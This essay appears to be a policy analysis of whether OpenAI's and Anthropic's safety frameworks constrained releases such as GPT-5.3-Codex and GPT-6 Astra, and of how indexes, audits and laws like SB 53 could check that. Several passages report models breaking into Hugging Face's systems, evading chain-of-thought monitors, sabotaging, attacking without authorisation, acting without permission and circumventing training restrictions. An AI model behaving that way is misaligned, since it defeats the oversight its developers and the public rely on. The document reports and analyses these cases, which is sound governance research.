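### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was in force at the time, defines two levels of dangerous ability. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting important software flaws.

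OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three cyber tests. The model did about as well as its predecessor on two of them. On the third, it succeeded at 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached High, so it applied the High rules as a precaution.

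OpenAI could have avoided that rating. It held that a model had to do very well on all three tests to be High, but that such results were not enough to prove that it was. The model had also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it.

For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires security controls, misuse safeguards before outside release, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Misalignment here means the model itself does something harmful that nobody asked for.

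OpenAI seems to have met the requirement on misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but that OpenAI held back full access through its API, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale. Vetted security professionals could apply for wider access. OpenAI also monitored use and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group found these measures sufficient.

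This rule was probably binding. OpenAI linked the safeguards to the High rating, and restricting the model was inconvenient for a company trying to regain the lead in AI coding. Even without the rule, OpenAI might have imposed some of the same limits for fear of bad publicity or lawsuits, so confidence in this conclusion should be moderate.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. California's SB 53 had made large developers' frameworks enforceable the month before. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.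 OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The text supports him on one point, because the phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", appears in the framework's column describing the risk, while the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. The requirement therefore appears to cover any model rated High in cybersecurity.

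But OpenAI had a better defence than the one it used. An appendix to the framework lists several ways to show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and one is to show that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could have accepted that the clause applied and argued that it had complied in this way. It would then have needed evidence of compliance, which an exempt company does not need.

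OpenAI's evidence was mixed. The appendix refers to tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the framework is meant to guard against. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and expert judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Irregular's result supports OpenAI's view. But OpenAI also wrote in the system card that the model's performance in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found the model better at sabotage than earlier ones and warned that this might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

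The allegation is also incomplete, because the disputed clause concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI and a public release does not prove a breach. Outsiders cannot see how many employees were using the model or under what controls. In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI may have broken this rule, but confidence in that finding should be low. Its clarification also resembles a rule change, because OpenAI published a narrower reading alongside the model that benefited from it. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That criticism holds even if OpenAI's reading is right, because it could easily have published the same sentence a month earlier.

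### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model more severely, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work. Version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 2 April, was in force. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the restriction largely to the model's cyber abilities and said the policy had not required it.

Anthropic therefore held back for reasons outside the rule. Its statement about the policy is credible because a company that wanted credit for its framework would have had good reason to claim the opposite. Its account of its motives is harder to check. Large models are expensive to run, and a company short of computing power gives up less revenue by limiting access, so a shortage may also have influenced the decision.

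The case also suggests that a developer may restrict a model with strong cyber abilities even when no rule requires it. If a competitor with such a rule does the same, the rule may have influenced that decision less than it appears to.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. For models at this level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

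OpenAI described what it did in three posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The table also includes an earlier incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
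|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped research runs in which its leading models could run code or use internet tools, then let them resume case by case. Paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
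| 18 August | Continued some Astra work under the new controls, while many other tasks and its largest planned training run stayed on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers |

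OpenAI paused a lot of work but did not completely halt Astra's development. Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on when the duty to halt began and what would end it.

The duty to halt arguably began on 7 August. In February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. If the same reasoning applied to Critical, the halt should have started at once. But the framework distinguishes between models that have reached Critical and models that OpenAI only expects to reach it. It requires extra safeguards for both, although the instruction to halt appears only next to the Critical threshold. On that reading, OpenAI did not have to halt until it rated Astra Critical, and by then it considered the safeguards ready.

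OpenAI's duty ends once it has specified a Critical standard. It does not have to publish the standard, so it could have written one just before the announcement. The framework lists six groups of security practices for High models but has no equivalent list for Critical ones. In August OpenAI described stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring for Astra. These measures may have been its Critical standard, even though OpenAI did not call them that. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI broke the rule, largely because of how the rule is worded.

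In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, mentions a revised version. OpenAI therefore handled its first Critical model under a version it had expected to replace by then. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had not promised to make the update.

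### How strong the evidence on Astra was

OpenAI's experts had Astra work without guidance on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that result to argue for a lower rating, but did not. A Critical rating also gives the model some publicity, though it would cost OpenAI money if it delayed the product.

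The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm to be in place before release. OpenAI believed its safeguards met this standard, and its own tests gave some support for that view. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also added classifiers and monitoring, so the remaining 8.5 per cent is not the share of attacks that would succeed in practice.

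Other results were less reassuring. Part of the monitoring reads the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating content out of that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reported that Astra was more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two results come from different tests, so both can be true.

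OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review leadership's decisions. The public has only a summary of the internal report that leadership relied on. OpenAI sensibly left out details that might help attackers, but this also means that nobody outside the company can fully check the judgement.

### What the Critical level changed

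The July incident is the main reason it is hard to tell whether the rule was binding. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the incident and the evidence about Astra, and it would surely have tightened security after the break-in even without a framework. The two-week training pause is therefore weak evidence that the framework mattered.

OpenAI's monitoring rules allow a better comparison. OpenAI required the new monitoring for training and testing with tools on every model at least as capable as Sol. After 7 August, it extended the monitoring for Astra alone to every use of the model with tools. The incident can explain the monitoring required for both models, but the extension for Astra followed from the possible Critical rating. The extension was also expensive, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

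This still does not isolate the effect of the written rule. OpenAI's engineers might have reacted the same way to Astra's test results if nobody had defined a Critical level. But the framework gave them a definition, a set of tests and a group whose job was to review the results, and OpenAI announced its conclusion the morning after reaching it. Without a framework, the response would probably have been slower or weaker. The rule was probably binding on how OpenAI developed Astra (moderate confidence).

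The case is weaker for the restrictions at release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and a company does not accept that kind of complaint lightly. But OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme for models rated High, so only the additional limits can be due to the Critical rating. Anthropic had also limited Mythos Preview even more strictly, though no rule required it.

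### GPT-6.1 Astra and an unpublished standard

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. In some tests the model acted without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

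These failures concerned how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave, so they do not correspond to any of the 2025 framework's capability thresholds, which cover what a model is able to do. The framework covers such tendencies among its safeguards against misalignment. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it consistently follows instructions, and lying to a user would count as evidence against that claim. But OpenAI presents this material as illustrative and sets no pass mark.

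The published text therefore contains a reason to worry about GPT-6.1 Astra but no standard that an outsider could have used to predict the decision. Jain did not attribute the decision to the framework in the press accounts either. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which retells a Wall Street Journal interview, adds that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The bar may have been the previous model's performance or a fixed score that GPT-6 Astra had passed. If it was the previous model's performance, a future model could fail by scoring slightly below its predecessor, even if it was safer than everything OpenAI sold a year earlier.

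The decision was a setback for OpenAI, which had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex and announced the news a day before its annual developer conference. But it had added two other models to the GPT-6 range the week before, so it still had something new to offer.

The timing allows for another explanation. On 25 September OpenAI had disclosed that a different model had got around its restrictions during training, and it then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added precautions. That would have been an awkward week to launch a product designed to work with little human help. OpenAI most likely held back for reasons outside its published rules. It may well have applied an internal rule strictly, but outsiders cannot give it much credit for keeping to a standard they have never seen.

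Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as telling CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. This suggests a lower bar for internal use. A company that shelves a public release may still use the model itself, and a model that exceeds its permissions could cause harm during internal use.

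### The findings side by side

| Release | Rule or promise | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Share test results | xAI broke it, if the draft counted | Moderate |
| Grok 4 | Cyber thresholds in the draft | The model exceeded them, but xAI had no final rule in force | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Report on safety | Google broke it, if an experimental version counts as a release | Low |
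| GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against misuse before release | Binding | Moderate |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI may have broken it or narrowed it on the day of release | Low |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic held back for reasons outside it | High that the policy did not require this, lower on the motive |
| GPT-6 Astra | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | Outsiders cannot tell | Not applicable |
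| GPT-6 Astra | Extra safeguards during development | Binding, together with the July incident | Moderate |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sufficient safeguards before release | Possibly binding on the cyber functions | Low |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No published threshold | OpenAI held back for reasons outside its published rules | Moderate |

The rules that appear to have been binding changed the conditions of a release, such as who got access and what monitoring applied. None of these cases provides good evidence that a published threshold stopped a finished model from being released. The only finished model that a developer shelved had failed an unpublished standard.

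### What outsiders cannot see

The most important missing document is usually the original launch plan. Without it, nobody can measure or explain a delay. Outsiders also rarely see whether safety staff wanted stricter conditions than leadership accepted, or which tests the developer ran but left out of the system card.

Even a delay that a company honestly describes as time spent on safety may not be due to the rule. Launching a model also takes servers, contracts, legal review and repairs to ordinary faults. If the safety work takes *s* weeks and everything else takes *c* weeks, and the company does both at the same time, then

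delay caused by the safety work = max(0, *s* − *c*).

Suppose the servers take eight weeks to prepare and the safety tests take six. The company can truthfully announce that it spent six weeks on safety before launch, but it would have launched on the same day without the tests. If the tests take ten weeks, they delay the launch by two. But if the company would have run those tests even without a framework, the framework caused none of that delay.

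Commercial and legal motives are hard to separate from safety because they often lead to the same decision. A company that fears being sued over a cyberattack has a financial reason to restrict its model. One that lacks the capacity to serve every customer may prefer to say it is limiting access out of caution. Since SB 53 took effect, a developer may also follow its framework because it fears a fine. The framework's rule is still binding, but partly because of the law, and the same framework might have less effect on a developer the law doesn't cover.

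Some evidence can narrow the possible explanations for a release decision. Job advertisements and contracts with outside testers may show when safety work started, and customers may have been told an earlier launch date. If a company restricts only the functions its threshold covers, safety is a better explanation than a shortage of servers, which would normally affect all heavy users.

### Why well-known cases are a biased sample

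The table includes no cases in which a company followed its rule and the rule changed nothing. Such cases are probably the most common, since most model updates come nowhere near a dangerous threshold, but journalists have no reason to write about them.

Press coverage can exaggerate both how often companies break their rules and how often the rules change their decisions. Suppose developers make 100 release decisions. They break a rule in 5, change their plans because of a rule in 10, and do what they would have done without the rule in the other 85. The press covers 4 of the 5 breaches, 3 of the 10 changed plans and 2 of the other 85 decisions. A reader who knows only these 9 cases finds a breach in 44 per cent of them, although the true rate is 5 per cent, and a plan changed by a rule in a third of them, although the true rate is a tenth.

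Companies also bias the sample by choosing what to disclose. They tend to announce delays that make them look careful, as OpenAI did three times in August and September, but have little reason to mention a warning that managers overruled, and a well-hidden breach never enters the sample. Developers that publish detailed frameworks and system cards also give critics more material to check their conduct against. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a specific clause because OpenAI had published one, an accusation that a developer with no framework cannot face.

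Anyone comparing developers should therefore list every model each one released over a fixed period, such as a year, before looking at the news. The procedure can then start with the uneventful cases. In many of them, the model will have been far below every threshold and the rule will have required only routine tests. Those cases are weak evidence of whether a company would obey its framework under pressure, so the ones to study closely are those in which a model came near a threshold, whether or not anyone complained.

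## Scoring and verification that follow decisions

An index maker can also base a score on a list of every release. For each release, it would ask for a decision record that states the rule in force, the test results, the launch plan before those results came in, who decided, and what changed. A record is complete if an outsider could reconstruct the decision from it.

Suppose an index scores firms on how many of ten documents they have published, such as a safety framework and a committee charter. Firm A has published nine but has a complete decision record for only one of its four releases last year. Firm B has published five but has complete records for all four of its releases.

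| Score out of 100 | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | 90 | 50 |
| Decision records alone | 25 | 100 |
| Both, weighted equally | 57.5 | 75 |

If decision records get a share *w* of the total weight, firm A scores 90 − 65*w* and firm B scores 50 + 50*w*. The firms tie when *w* is about 0.35. An index that gave decision records only a fifth of the weight would still rank firm A ahead, 77 to 60.

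A firm can keep complete records and still make bad decisions. Firm B's records might show that its chief executive overruled the testers all four times. Firm B gets credit in the score for letting others judge its decisions, but somebody still has to judge whether those decisions were good.

### How firm A could catch up

Firm A could ask its lawyers to write the three missing records. Its score would rise to 95, but its decisions would not change, because it had already released the models.

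The index maker can make this harder by requiring companies to submit test results and launch plans to an auditor before each decision. A company worried about secrecy could instead submit a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint proves that the file existed on that date, but not that the company wrote it honestly. If delays earn points, firm A could submit a plan with an impossibly early launch date and then "delay" to the date it always intended. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the plan with what the firm had told customers and when it had booked servers.

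Firm A could also set its thresholds too high for its models to reach. Suppose its four models score 40, 48, 55 and 61 on a test of dangerous ability, and its framework requires safeguards at 80. The firm can then produce four complete and truthful records, each showing that no safeguards were required. SaferAI's scoring of frameworks has the same weakness.

One remedy is to report separately how many releases came near a threshold, so that firm A gets "untested" instead of full marks. Another is for the auditor to apply a common reference threshold. With a threshold of 50, two of firm A's models would have needed safeguards. But companies can then aim to score just below the common threshold, so an auditor should be suspicious if many models score 49.

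### Sampling releases

Checking every release is expensive at a company that makes many. An auditor can instead draw a random sample after the year ends, when the company can no longer prepare only the cases it expects the auditor to see. If a company makes 20 releases and skips the proper review for 5 of them, a sample of four will include at least one of the five with probability

1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17) = 0.72.

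The company can lower its chance of being caught by adding trivial updates. If it added 20 small, well-documented releases, the same sample would include a bad case only 43 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore check every release near a threshold and sample only the rest.

A company can also avoid the sample by not calling something a release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has a useful definition, under which a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, whatever it calls the model. The definition excludes making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it, and a company could try to stretch that exception by arguing that the public is evaluating an "experimental" version.

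### Using outcomes

The frameworks are meant to prevent harm, but serious incidents are so rare that an index counting them would do little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones over a few years. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance. The careful developer has a 94 per cent chance of getting through three years without one, and the careless developer has a 73 per cent chance. An investor who initially thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless should be only 56 per cent confident that it is careful after three years without a serious incident.

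An incident is stronger evidence, and one in a year should make the same investor 83 per cent confident that the developer is careless. But if an index deducts points for every reported incident, companies will look less hard for incidents and report fewer of them. The index can reduce this problem by deducting much more for incidents that outsiders discover than for those the company reports promptly.

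SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These reports would be excellent data for an index, but they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals, which cannot be used to compare companies.

### Deducting points for weaker text

Some frameworks weaken in ways that are easy to miss. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's August 2025 framework used "may" where the draft had used "would", and no longer committed the company to let outside teams test its safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also dropped a benchmark that gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration.

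An index can deduct points for such changes when the company gives no reason. Companies will respond by always giving a reason, as large developers in California now must. A general statement that the company has "learned from experience" should not be enough to avoid the deduction. An assessor can check whether the reason refers to evidence the company had before the change, and whether the new text replaces the protection the company removed.

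Large deductions may also discourage strong promises. Suppose an index scores promises from 0 to 10. One company weakens its promise from 8 to 6 and loses another 4 points as a penalty, which leaves it with 2. A competitor that never promised more than 3 keeps its 3, even though its promise is weaker. A 2-point penalty that expires after a year would draw attention to the change but leave the first company with 4, still ahead of the competitor.

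Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its unconditional pause commitment, so it would avoid this deduction. The index therefore has to score both what the new text requires and how the company made the change.

### Undisclosed and changing criteria

Companies find it harder to prepare for questions they have not seen. But they cannot work to meet secret criteria, and a company with a low score may suspect favouritism. The Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers choose their own weights, still publishes advice on how each company can raise its grade "with relatively modest effort". Some of that advice would change who makes decisions, such as its recommendation that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

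Publishing a criterion does little harm if companies can meet it only by doing what the index maker wants. Secrecy is more useful for criteria that are easy to fake. An index maker could therefore announce that it will examine release decisions and explain what a complete record contains, but keep secret which releases it will sample and what it will ask the staff involved. It can publish the questions after grading so that companies can challenge mistakes.

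Changing the criteria each year also limits gaming, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. One solution is to grade a single year under both the old and new criteria. Suppose the average in 2027 is 60 under the old criteria and 45 under the new ones, and in 2028 it is 50 under the new ones. Without the 2027 score under the new criteria, readers would see a 10-point fall, though companies had improved by 5 points. A cheaper alternative is to keep a fixed core of criteria and report its score separately.

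### What an audit can establish

An index maker who relies on companies' own records needs someone to check those records. An auditor can check whether the company followed the steps in its policy (a procedural audit) or whether its judgement of the risk was sound (a substantive audit).

Suppose a framework requires safeguards for any model that scores 50 or higher on a cyber test, and a new model scores 48. A procedural auditor would confirm that the test took place before release, that qualified staff ran it and that the right executive signed the decision. A substantive auditor would also ask whether the testers had given the model the tools a real attacker would use. If she repeated the test with better tools and the model scored 63, she would find that the company had followed its policy but released the model without the safeguards it needed.

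A procedural audit can therefore detect when a company does not carry out its policy, but it will usually miss means–ends decoupling. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Stelling and colleagues assessed, promised a third-party compliance review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 promised more, with annual external compliance audits and outside expert advice on its risk assessments.

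Procedural audits are still worth having because they are cheaper, they can detect backdated records, and two competent auditors should usually reach the same answer. Substantive audits depend more on expertise and judgement, so a company has more to gain from choosing a lenient auditor. But METR told readers in November that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold, which a reviewer who only checked signatures could not have done.

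The auditor also has to be free to publish. None of the twelve frameworks committed the company to letting outside evaluators write their reports without its interference.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who arrives after a release depends on the evidence the company kept. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even tests just before release come too late, because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in began much earlier in development. Auditors also can't assess some risks by testing the model alone, because those risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all internal uses of the model.

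In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies have since begun to do so, on different terms.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. METR is a better test of embedded evaluation because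 it is a non-profit and has already disagreed with Anthropic in public.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* provide further details.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
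| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |

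These assessments are substantive and go deeper than a compliance review. But none of the assessors' tasks, as OpenAI describes them, is to check whether a release followed the company's Preparedness Framework. The assessors may find that the tests behind a decision were weak without examining the decision itself.

OpenAI also controls much of what Apollo's researchers can see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that they may talk only to staff whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain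 how it limits the conclusions.

That right to disclose is valuable because it lets readers see where evidence is missing, though it does not supply that evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The limit on whom Apollo may talk to is enough to support his argument.

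Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

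Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. It also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. An index should therefore give few points for having an embedded evaluator, and more for a published finding with an account of what the company changed in response.

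### What the laws check

SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that enforces companies' own frameworks. Most of its duties apply to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power.

| Duty | What someone can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | Whether conduct matched the text | Whether the text was strict enough |
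| Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | What changed and the stated reason | Whether the reason is good, since nobody has to approve it |
| Publish a report by the time of release | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The full results |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Whether the developer has assessed those risks | Anything the public might want to verify, since the summaries are confidential |
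| Let staff who manage these risks report dangers and violations | Evidence missing from public documents | What contractors know, since the protections leave them out |

The 30-day rule lets developers release a model under a weakened framework before they justify the change. For example, a developer could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 8 March and publish its justification on 31 March. Requiring developers to publish the justification before the new text can apply to any release would prevent this.

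SB 53 does not require an audit either. A framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the release report must state how far they were involved, but the developer decides how much to involve them. Developers that redact a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years. Lawmakers could extend that duty to launch plans and internal risk reports, which are the most useful records for reconstructing a decision.

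Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which are up to $1 million. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even the smallest of the large developers takes in about $1.4 million a day, so one maximum fine costs it less than a day's revenue. Bad publicity and the prospect of several violations may deter it more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A state can bring such a case under many laws, so the lawsuit alone does not show that the fines for breaching a framework are effective.

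The EU's code of practice goes further than SB 53 in one respect. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. An official can therefore object to a vague framework before the company has broken any promise. New York's RAISE Act also sets duties for large developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's registry of auditors is meant to help supply people for such work. The important detail in any audit requirement is whether auditors may question the company's thresholds and tests. If they may only check that the company followed its own procedures, firm A's threshold of 80 would pass every year.

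Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

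The board committee is the easiest of the four to set up for show. As worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord requires "an independent committee of the board" to oversee the controls, receive the auditors' reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety, so it could meet much of this requirement without changing anything. An index that gave a point for having the committee would repeat the mistake of the ratings that rewarded the imaginary manufacturer.

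The auditors' reports could make these committees more useful than the manufacturer's committee. If an auditor reports a fault in March and the company releases a model with the same fault in June, the committee cannot claim it did not know. But outsiders can hold the committee accountable for what it knew only if someone publishes the report, or at least how many faults the auditor found and how many the company fixed before release.

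### Whether penalties make promises vaguer

The main objection to fining companies for breaking their own frameworks is that companies will promise less, writing that they "may" delay a release rather than that they "will". As with any reward or penalty that covers only what others can measure, the law may discourage the behaviour it was meant to encourage. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why a company might prefer vague wording.

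The fine is probably too small to affect the wording much. If a company thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a firm promise, a fine of $1 million adds an expected cost of $50,000. Under the earlier limit of $10 million, it would have been $500,000, still little for a company of this size. A company's lawyers may worry more that customers or investors could use a proven breach in their own lawsuits.

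There is no good evidence yet on how much SB 53 has changed the wording of frameworks. xAI and Google DeepMind both introduced more discretionary language in August and September 2025, before the governor signed the bill on 29 September. They may have anticipated the law, since the bill was public, but they may also have wanted more freedom for ordinary commercial reasons. A fair test would compare later revisions by companies that SB 53 covers with revisions by similar companies that it does not cover.

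Stelling and colleagues reply that legal exposure is partly intended, because frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable. That is a good answer to a company that complains about being held to its commitments, but the company can still write weaker ones next time.

A better answer is to require by law that every framework name at least a measurable threshold, the action that follows, and the person who decides. A company whose framework said only what it "may" do would then break the law as soon as it published the framework. But legislators may choose the wrong minimum, and they revise laws more slowly than companies revise policies. They could let the company set the threshold and have a regulator or auditor assess whether it is low enough to matter.

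Audits of conduct also reduce the reward for vagueness, because an auditor can report what a company did whether or not it had promised anything. An index that marks down discretionary language has the same effect, although a company that fears a lawsuit more than a low grade will use such language anyway. SB 53's ban on materially false statements helps a little. A company that promises only to "consider" outside testing can still be fined for falsely saying that testing took place, unless it said so in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

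The objection is therefore strongest against a law that punishes broken promises but sets no minimum for what companies must promise. Legislators could limit the damage by setting a minimum and fining companies that breach it. A company that missed one of its own stricter targets would be fined if it hid the miss, but not if it disclosed it before release. Companies would then risk less by publishing ambitious promises, but could also abandon them more easily.
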